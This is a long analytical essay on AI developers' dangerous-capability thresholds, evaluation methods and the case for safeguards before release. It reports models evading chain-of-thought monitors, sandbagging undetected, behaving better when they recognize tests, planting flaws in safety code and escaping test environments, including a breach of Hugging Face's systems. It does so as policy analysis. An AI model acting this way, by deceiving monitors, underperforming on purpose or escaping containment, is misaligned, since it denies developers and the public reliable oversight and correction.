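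In 2025, Anthropic added protections because it could not rule out that its model had reached the lower threshold, but in 2026 it did not treat uncertainty about the upper threshold, CB-2, as enough reason to add more. The rules had changed in the meantime, and Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections in place, so the second decision was less risky than a release with no special safeguards. But CB-2 concerns much worse weapons, which seem to call for at least as much caution.

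*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on tests in which people worked with the model. Experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, which fell short in strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The reviewers knew of no additions to the automated CB-2 tests after May. Relying on people makes sense because automated tests have trouble measuring judgment, but it makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check and requires Anthropic to repeat slow, expensive work whenever a model improves.

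### Whether tests overstate the help a model gives

Question-and-answer tests are cheap and quick to repeat, but they may overstate how much a model would help a novice, because the examiner has worked out which question to ask. A novice may be unable to tell what went wrong in an experiment or recognize a bad answer, and may lack practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions.

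Anthropic accepts much of this. It argues that quiz results are not enough, and that developers should run tests that involve real people and closely resemble the threat. It also says they should compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. Its planning trials follow that advice by measuring what participants produce, with a control group to show how much they could have produced without Claude.

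However, small groups make the results uncertain. Suppose each plan either passes or fails, and access to a model raises a participant's chance of passing from 30% to 50%. With ten people in each group, the control group would still do as well or better by luck in about one trial in four. Deloitte's detailed scoring gives more information than a pass mark, but a few unusually able participants can still change the outcome.

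A good plan is also only one part of the work. If a project has five independent stages and a novice has a 30% chance of success at each, the chance of completing it is about 0.24%. A model that raises the chance to 50% at one stage increases the overall chance by two-thirds, to about 0.4%. A model that does so at all five stages increases it to about 3.1%, nearly thirteen times the original figure. A trial of planning alone cannot distinguish between these two models, so it could overstate the risk from the first or understate the risk from the second.

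Later trials have moved closer to laboratory work. Anthropic ran a virology trial aimed at its old ASL-4 level, according to an earlier system card. It ran two more for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols (written laboratory procedures) and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Protocols are a better test than general plans because a missing step or a wrong quantity can ruin an experiment, but writing a good protocol is still easier than carrying it out.

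Trials are also difficult to compare because researchers disagree about who counts as a non-expert, which threats to include, what the control group may use and how to score the results. For example, one trial might recruit biology graduates and another people with no scientific training. A model could help the second group far more but still leave them much further from a weapon. Developers could make their results more useful by settling these choices, and how much uplift would cross the threshold, before a trial starts.

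The objection does not show that the danger is small, because a determined attacker with months to practise may get more out of a model than a participant with two days and little personal stake. Quizzes can still help rule out danger, since a model that cannot answer basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the work. They stop being useful for this once models answer nearly every question correctly, and developers then have to rely on slower tests with people.

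The problem is smaller in cybersecurity, because a tester can give a model a copy of real software and see whether the exploit it writes works, without needing a novice or a laboratory. Such a test usually lacks a defender who notices the attack and responds, so it may overstate what the model could do to a well-guarded company.

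## Thresholds for autonomy: automated AI research and misaligned systems

The thresholds for autonomy concern people's control over AI. A model might speed up AI research until its developer can no longer check each new system properly, or it might act against the developer. The thresholds for biology and hacking cover harm that a model could do, or help a person do, fairly directly.

"Autonomy" can refer to speeding up AI research, to working for long periods without direction, or to working against human oversight. A model can do any one of these without the others. A model that gives researchers excellent answers could greatly speed up their work without acting alone. An agent that spends a week reconciling a company's accounts without direction adds nothing to AI research. A model that deliberately fails a safety test is working against oversight, even if it can do little else by itself.

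The combination is more worrying than any of them alone. A model that does much of a company's research without supervision has many chances to tamper with the next model and with the evidence that the next model is safe.

### Why OpenAI split up its autonomy category

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework put all of these risks into one category, Model Autonomy. A model could reach the top level either by surviving and copying itself in the outside world or by doing AI research unaided. In April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement its own Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds. The rest of Model Autonomy became Research Categories, which have no thresholds.

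OpenAI separated self-improvement from the other abilities because it carries a distinct danger and needs different tests. The danger is a rapid rise in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. OpenAI thought its accounts of how the other abilities could lead to severe harm were not yet developed enough to set thresholds.

Four of the five Research Categories deal with autonomy in some sense:

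| Category | What the model does | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carries out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, acquires resources and causes severe harm through crime | Make this a Tracked Category |
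| Sandbagging | Performs differently in tests than in real conditions | Find a way to test around it, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceives people, colludes with the models that monitor it, or plants flaws in safety code | Show that safeguards still work, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |

For the first two categories, OpenAI considers only what a model can do. For sandbagging and undermining safeguards, it also considers the model's propensity, or how inclined it is to do these things. Propensity is harder to test than capability because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

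The replication category excludes models that rely on abilities OpenAI tracks in other categories, so a model that kept itself running by breaking into servers would fall under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it may leave little in the replication category, since hacking is an obvious way for a model to gain unauthorized access to computers.

Another weakness is that a model could be very good at undermining safeguards without crossing any threshold. OpenAI responds to this ability only if the model is also rated High or Critical in another area. This matters less now that its leading models have such ratings, but a model that is good at deception and mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger the response.

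### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. OpenAI treats this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, not as a disaster in itself. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical.

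A Critical model can improve AI recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

- **Leading indicator:** the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

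OpenAI's example of a sped-up generation is going from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, in four weeks. That implies a normal interval of about 20 weeks. OpenAI fears that at the faster pace, new abilities and risks could appear too quickly for its current oversight to identify them.

OpenAI can confirm the lagging indicator only after the fact. If "several months" means four, then at four weeks per generation OpenAI would have built four new generations before it could say that the pace had lasted long enough. At the 2024 rate, the same progress would have taken about 80 weeks. A rule that halts development at Critical would therefore take effect when OpenAI was already well past the model that started the acceleration.

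The leading indicator should solve this problem, but OpenAI does not explain what "superhuman" means here. An agent might run experiments better than any person and still be poor at choosing which ones to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it lists tests for High and some "additional informational assessments", but no tests for Critical.

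The two levels are also far apart. If AI tripled the pace of OpenAI's progress, the effect would be well beyond that of giving everyone a good assistant, but it would not meet the lagging indicator.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company tests models only on AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. Rapid progress in AI could also bring all the other dangers sooner.

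A model can cross this threshold in two ways. The first is substitution, which requires Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If the human staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $4 billion would qualify, even if they worked no faster. A model that made every researcher ten times as productive but could not work without them would not qualify in this way.

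The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic sets several conditions. It must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best earlier period of at least three model generations without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

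Anthropic's conditions are easier to meet than OpenAI's in some respects. They require research to move twice as fast rather than five times as fast, and only a plausible link to automation. Anthropic can also act on an expected speedup instead of waiting for months of results. A company that shortened its generations from 20 weeks to eight, mainly by automating research, would be moving two and a half times as fast. It could cross Anthropic's threshold at half the speed required by OpenAI's lagging indicator.

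OpenAI always compares current progress with 2024, whereas Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. If progress had sped up after 2024 for reasons other than AI, Anthropic's baseline would rise, and its threshold would be twice the new rate.

Google DeepMind divided the subject similarly in its 2025 framework. A model reached one critical level if people had used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reached another if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Replacing one team is easier than replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, but "comparable" is a stricter cost limit than a factor of five.

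### What double and fivefold speed would mean

Anthropic illustrates doubled progress with a hypothetical year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", meaning that the new model is as good as one trained with the old algorithms on nine times the original computing power.

A ninefold yearly scale-up compounds to 81-fold (9 × 9) over two years. Doubling the rate of progress fits those two years into one, so the yearly scale-up becomes 81-fold, not 18-fold. At *s* times the normal speed, the yearly scale-up is 9 to the power of *s*. At OpenAI's fivefold speed, it is 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

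| Speed of progress | Scale-up in one year | Gain needed from algorithms if computing power still only triples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | 3 |
| Double | 81 | 27 |
| Fivefold | 59,049 | 19,683 |

Anthropic's ninefold rate is only an example, and OpenAI measures progress in model generations, so the last row assumes that progress in 2024 also amounted to a ninefold scale-up per year. The calculation also assumes that fivefold speed lasts a whole year, while OpenAI requires only several months. Four months at that speed would produce about a 39-fold scale-up, compared with about twofold at the normal rate.

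The most doubtful assumption is that computing power grows faster when the rest of AI progress does. AI can write better training code within days, but building chip factories and power stations takes much longer. If computing power only triples in the year, algorithms have to make up the difference, as the last column of the table shows. Doubling the overall rate of progress would then require algorithms to improve 27-fold in the year, which is three times the usual rate (27 is 3³), and a fivefold rate would require a 19,683-fold improvement, or nine times the usual rate (19,683 is 3⁹).

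If every ninefold scale-up brings a similar improvement, a 59,000-fold scale-up would give the company five years' worth of improvement in one year. It would not make a model 59,000 times as capable, but the people who test the models would have about ten weeks for work that used to take a year.

Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast still share the same chips, and some experiments take just as long to run. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold to clarify that it refers to progress in capabilities.

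### Thresholds for misaligned systems

Anthropic's other autonomy threshold concerns sabotage. It applies to AI systems that people trust with important work and sensitive assets. Such a system crosses the threshold if, when directed to, it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Sabotage by a model could lead to a catastrophe indirectly. Anthropic expects the risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence of whether they are safe. For example, a coding agent might hide a flaw in the software that tests the next model. The company would then release that model with false confidence in its safety, and the consequences might not appear for years.

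Sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible, because a company that discovers a planted flaw can usually repair it. The company's ability to catch sabotage therefore matters as much as the model's ability to attempt it. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As the models improve, developers will probably also need evidence about how the models tend to behave, along with monitoring and limits on access.

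Google DeepMind's 2025 framework took an exploratory approach to the same problem. It described a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that, without added safeguards, DeepMind could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. OpenAI has no comparable threshold. It deals with the danger partly through its Research Categories and partly by requiring safeguards against misalignment for models with dangerous cyber abilities.

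Recent OpenAI models show why an argument based on inability may soon stop working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which staff pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, which read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The model managed to underperform on tests without detection and sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

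Staff had told the model to do this, so the tests measured ability rather than propensity. The evidence on propensity was more encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the drop could reflect better behaviour or better concealment, and the model had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

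*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists OpenAI's findings that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. Mowshowitz concluded that chain-of-thought monitoring had lost most of its value where it mattered, or soon would, though monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts.

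Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because models have become much more capable even without written reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected the boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training, so their good behaviour on one point did not reliably predict their behaviour on others.

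A company that meets the threshold for automated research might be unable to trust its own case that its models are safe, because AI systems could have manipulated key evidence. Anthropic recommends that developers consider this possibility once AI systems do much of the work behind their risk assessments.

### How much research AI does at OpenAI

The most detailed figures on automated research inside a company come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans.

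In the Fortune report *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described this as more than three days of research output for every human day. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, including time spent on failed approaches, not how much they achieved. Since 3.1 working days is about 25 hours, the figure is roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each researcher.

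Use also varies widely among researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, but AI agents were not the only cause, because much more computing power had also become available.

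OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people continued to set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The company expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because tasks that AI cannot do will take up more of the remaining time. Suppose the steps of a project have to follow one another, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster but leaves the rest unchanged. The project would take 28% of its original time, or be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI completed that 80% instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. To reach fivefold speed in this way, OpenAI would have to automate at least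 four-fifths of the work, measured by the time it used to take.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants this system to work under human supervision, but if it also outperformed human scientists, it would seem to meet the leading indicator for Critical. This goal is therefore close to a level at which OpenAI's framework would require the company to stop until it had specified adequate safeguards.

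OpenAI's main defence of this plan is that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and build protections against other AI systems. Kahn finds the argument circular, since the proposed remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is not necessarily circular, because automation could speed up safety research more than capabilities research. But OpenAI says it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and Pachocki notes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Alignment is hard to measure, so automation may well help it less.

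Pachocki also expects, based on internal results, that AI could keep progressing at its present rate until systems largely drive their own development. His forecast is worth taking seriously because he has seen those results, but it does not show that OpenAI's research has already doubled in speed.

### Where the models stand

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it did not rate the model High for self-improvement. OpenAI had used five tests:

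- finding the causes of 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days;
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- shortening the training of a small language model;
- improving a small open-source model within five hours, using a single chip;
- competing in data-science contests.

The model scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI had chosen to indicate High capability. OpenAI regards debugging as a likely early sign of faster research because it involves searching through a lot of information but does not require new infrastructure.

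The small-model training test illustrates how far these tasks are from full automation. The score is the share of training time that the AI being tested removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Beating that score would be impressive engineering, but OpenAI cautions that the test does not show that an AI can design and run training at the largest scale.

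Eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it was the first model at that level that the company had deployed externally. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for acknowledging the result, but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the cases where they mattered most.

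A High rating implies that the model can act as a strong research engineer for everyone on the staff, but not that it can choose the company's research direction. The rating also gives little information about how much faster the company now works.

Anthropic had difficulty even earlier with a lower threshold in its previous policy, AI R&D-4, which covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. So it prepared a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

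## How a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Because a developer cannot directly check whether its model would help a terrorist build a weapon, it has to give the model safer, related tasks and judge from the results. At OpenAI, this process starts with automated tests and ends with a decision by the company's leadership.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first decides whether its framework covers the model. The framework covers new frontier models, significant agents, existing models whose conditions of use change significantly (for example, because OpenAI publishes the weights), and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

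A covered model then goes through a set of automated tests, each with a preset indicative threshold. OpenAI wants these tests to catch nearly all dangerous models and raise few false alarms. These aims conflict because a lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones.

A pass mark is also less exact than it looks when the test is small. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on OpenAI's 41-bug debugging test, but if those bugs are a random sample of the ones researchers encounter, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%.

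Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how the scores should be interpreted, and send it to the advisory group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it has not. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive". In a deep dive, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or outside testers run slower, more expensive studies, some in laboratories.

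OpenAI describes the "not crossed" finding only for models that score below the indicative thresholds. A model that scored above them would presumably need a deep dive before the group could make that finding.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, and OpenAI publishes results for major releases, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Stein-Perlman objected on ailabwatch that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. OpenAI could follow every step of the procedure with poor tests, so outsiders have to judge the tests' quality from the system cards.

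### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could achieve, so it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most powerful settings and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and manages its work). If it planned to publish the weights, it would also retrain the model for the test, since attackers could do the same.

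OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers set the model up badly. People also keep inventing better scaffolds after a model's release.

When METR replaced its testing software in January 2026, it found that the choice of software can affect a model's results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new, on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, though chance could explain that increase.

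Testers can also miss a capability if they make too few attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would fail all six about 53% of the time, and the testers might conclude that it could not do the task. An attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

These errors affect harmless and dangerous models alike. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is worse because a model might do it only on tests that could lead to restrictions. Suppose the indicative threshold is 70% and a model that could score 90% deliberately scores 60%. The score is still a correct lower bound on the model's ability, but the developer would not learn from it that the model can exceed the threshold.

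If OpenAI falls back on a cautious upper limit for a sandbagging model's capabilities, it might estimate that limit from the model's scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. But this response, like testing around the sandbagging, depends on someone already suspecting the model, and GPT-6 Astra has already underperformed without being detected. Allowing for sandbagging in every important test would be safer than waiting for evidence of it.

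Thorough elicitation is also dangerous, because staff have to remove the model's refusals and give it powerful tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach was one of at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

### Acting when a developer cannot rule out danger

Because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, a finding that it has not crossed a threshold always involves some inference. The finding is strong if experts tried hard for weeks to draw out the capability and the model still fell far short. If the model came close, or the tests were weak, the developer may be unable to rule the capability out.

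OpenAI's framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the advisory group's findings. Its closest provisions commit OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to add protections during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. But when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have delayed those protections by more than three weeks.

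When a developer restricts a model because it cannot rule out that the model is dangerous, the burden of proof shifts from people who want restrictions to people who want to carry on as usual. This standard also gives the developer a reason to test well, because poor testing leaves doubt, which leads to more restrictions. If restrictions required proof of danger, the developer could avoid them by testing less.

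The case for this standard is that treating a dangerous model as safe could do far more harm than treating a safe model as dangerous. Suppose extra safeguards cost $200 million in computing and delay, and would prevent $20 billion in damage if the model turned out to be dangerous. On average, they are worth the money once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Waiting until staff were 90% sure would make sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the damage they would prevent.

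Still, false alarms can waste time and computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026). OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra's results. But if Astra had been less capable than OpenAI feared, some of that time and computing power would have added little safety, and people who defend computer systems would have waited longer for a useful tool.

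No test can reduce the chance of danger to zero, so the standard also needs to specify how small that chance must be before a developer can rule a capability out. OpenAI does not specify this. With the same uncertain evidence that Anthropic had about novel weapons, another company could have said it was unable to rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, and added safeguards. Developers could reduce this ambiguity by stating in advance how much doubt they will accept.

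### When to test

Testing a model only just before release is too late for some risks. By then, someone may have stolen the weights, employees may have used the model for months, and the model may have had many chances to attack the systems used to train it. Developers therefore also need to test checkpoints during training. METR found that companies' policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

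OpenAI's current rule for checkpoints relies on forecasts to decide when to test. This is a weakness because, if a forecast is too low, nobody runs the test that would correct it.

A checkpoint tested partway through training may know a great deal about biology but follow instructions badly, and so do worse than the finished model will. Testers can give a copy some extra training first, but this takes time, during which the original keeps improving.

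Testing on a fixed schedule avoids relying on forecasts. OpenAI's old rule called for a test after each doubling of effective compute. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, that would mean a test about every 3.8 months, which is between Anthropic's former intervals of three and six months.

Any evaluation schedule leaves gaps in which a model can cross a threshold unnoticed. A developer can allow for this by acting at a warning level set somewhat below the threshold. Google DeepMind bases its risk assessments on "early-warning evaluations" of this kind and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical capability level.

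How far the warning level should be below the dangerous level depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. If ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every three, ability grows about 1.7-fold between tests (2 to the power of 3/4). A model just below 59% of the dangerous level at one test could reach that level by the next, so the warning level should be no higher than 59%.

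METR's time horizons give a more realistic growth rate. In its January 2026 analysis, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only models since 2024. This table gives the highest safe warning level, as a share of the dangerous level, at each rate:

| Time between tests | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
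| One month | 85% | 79% |
| Three months | 62% | 49% |
| Six months | 38% | 24% |

METR's figures for two of Anthropic's models fit this range. Claude Opus 4 had a time horizon of 101 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months later, had one of 320 minutes. At that pace, a company that tested every six months would need to set its warning level at about 32% of the threshold.

The table assumes that the developer gets its results and can respond to them immediately. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. At the faster growth rate, a developer that tests every three months would have to lower its warning level from 49% to about 32% if results take two weeks and new safeguards take another six.

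The company also needs a margin for measurement error. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. To allow for an error of that size, the company would have to set its warning level at about 14% of the dangerous level. The warning could then come more than eight months early, and staff might learn to ignore it. The margin could be narrower if the company tested more often and prepared safeguards in advance.

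The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer needs both the horizon and the growth rate to know how far its model is from the dangerous level and how fast the model is approaching it.

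Equal proportional increases in a time horizon can also require very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A warning level set at a percentage of the dangerous horizon could therefore give much less notice at some points on the scale than at others.

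The test tasks are also unusual in having clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolation predicted. A margin based on METR's trend may therefore be too wide for automated research. This is less likely for hacking, where a model can often check for itself whether an exploit works.

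### When models outgrow the tests

To measure a model's ability, testers need some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. When the best models complete nearly all of a test's tasks, the test is saturated, and a high score no longer shows how much more a model could do.

In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By May, METR was warning that its measurements were unreliable for models able to complete tasks that take people more than 16 hours. It had doubled its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but still had only 31, and had timed people on just five of them. It estimated the times for the rest, because paying experts to spend days on each task is slow and expensive. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving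 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

Saturation also affects tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, an ability that matters because monitors read that reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour. The range is this wide because the model came close to completing the whole set of tasks. If the threshold were 30 minutes, for instance, this estimate would not show whether the model had crossed it.

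A model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested can seem safer than it is, and harder tasks do not fix this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, staff will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate.

This problem may be growing, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than the version before it. Developers can make tests more realistic, but a realistic hacking test needs real tools and a convincing network, which would make an escape by the model more harmful.

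For automated research, a developer can also look at how fast its own models are improving. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's outside assessment of the company, which Cotra did not work on. The assessment found that progress at Anthropic between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

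Cotra's conclusion is plausible but does not follow from those figures alone. Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained period before AI gave much help, which may not be the year before October 2025. A doubling since last year might fall short of the threshold if progress was faster in some earlier period, but the true acceleration could be more than double if AI was already speeding up the work last year.

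Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

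## The argument for safeguards before release

Two companies could have identical copies of a model that can break into well-defended networks and help a novice make a known biological weapon. One company sells access to the public, while the other never releases its copy and uses it only internally, mainly for research and programming.

The second company has no malicious customers, which removes a large risk. If one person in a million would use such a model to attempt mass murder, a company with 100 million customers would have about 100 such people among them, while a company with 5,000 employees would have a 0.5% chance of employing even one.

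Other risks remain. A thief could copy the weights at either company, and an employee at either could misuse the model. The model could also do damage by itself during testing, or interfere with the training of its successor. If it speeds up research enough, staff may no longer be able to check what they are building. The second company also gets less help finding problems, because no customers or outside researchers use its model.

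The argument for safeguards before release has four premises:

1. Some severe harms do not require a release.
2. Models can become capable of these harms while they are still internal, and the best internal models are ahead of the public ones.
3. Safeguards designed for release do not prevent these harms.
4. The expected benefit of earlier safeguards justifies their cost and the delay.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

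Much of this argument comes from METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). At the time, many companies' policies focused on testing models just before release. METR argued that a developer can endanger people outside the company merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. It accepted that testing just before release suits cars, toys and medical devices, because these mainly endanger their users. It compared these AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens and companies that develop nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

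The comparison with pathogens is imperfect because model weights do nothing until someone runs them on suitable computers. However, a developer has to run a new model to find out what it can do, while a laboratory usually has a rough idea of what its pathogen can do.

Some risks exist even if a model is never released, and the simplest is theft. METR points out that training a model is harder to reverse than releasing it. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but the weights are worth stealing for as long as they exist.

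In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think an internal model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The argument for early safeguards requires only that the risk be serious before release, even if it is no higher than afterwards.

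A company has few employees and can vet them, which is a reason to worry less about insiders. The arithmetic above supports this, but it treats an employee as no more dangerous than a customer. Delaney and colleagues note that staff may use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual safety filters. Some also have access to the weights, the company's code and its security controls. Vetting helps, but a foreign government or criminal group might later recruit someone who passed it.

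The evidence for the danger from employees is mostly reasoning about what they could do rather than past disasters. It is stronger for theft, a familiar problem at companies with valuable secrets, than for an employee secretly building a weapon.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) that a company's internal models could give a small group of insiders great power without anyone outside noticing. Vetting employees would not help if the people misusing the model were the company's own leaders. METR likewise doubted that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI.

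### Harm by the model itself

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. Models broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to OpenAI's hacking test. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

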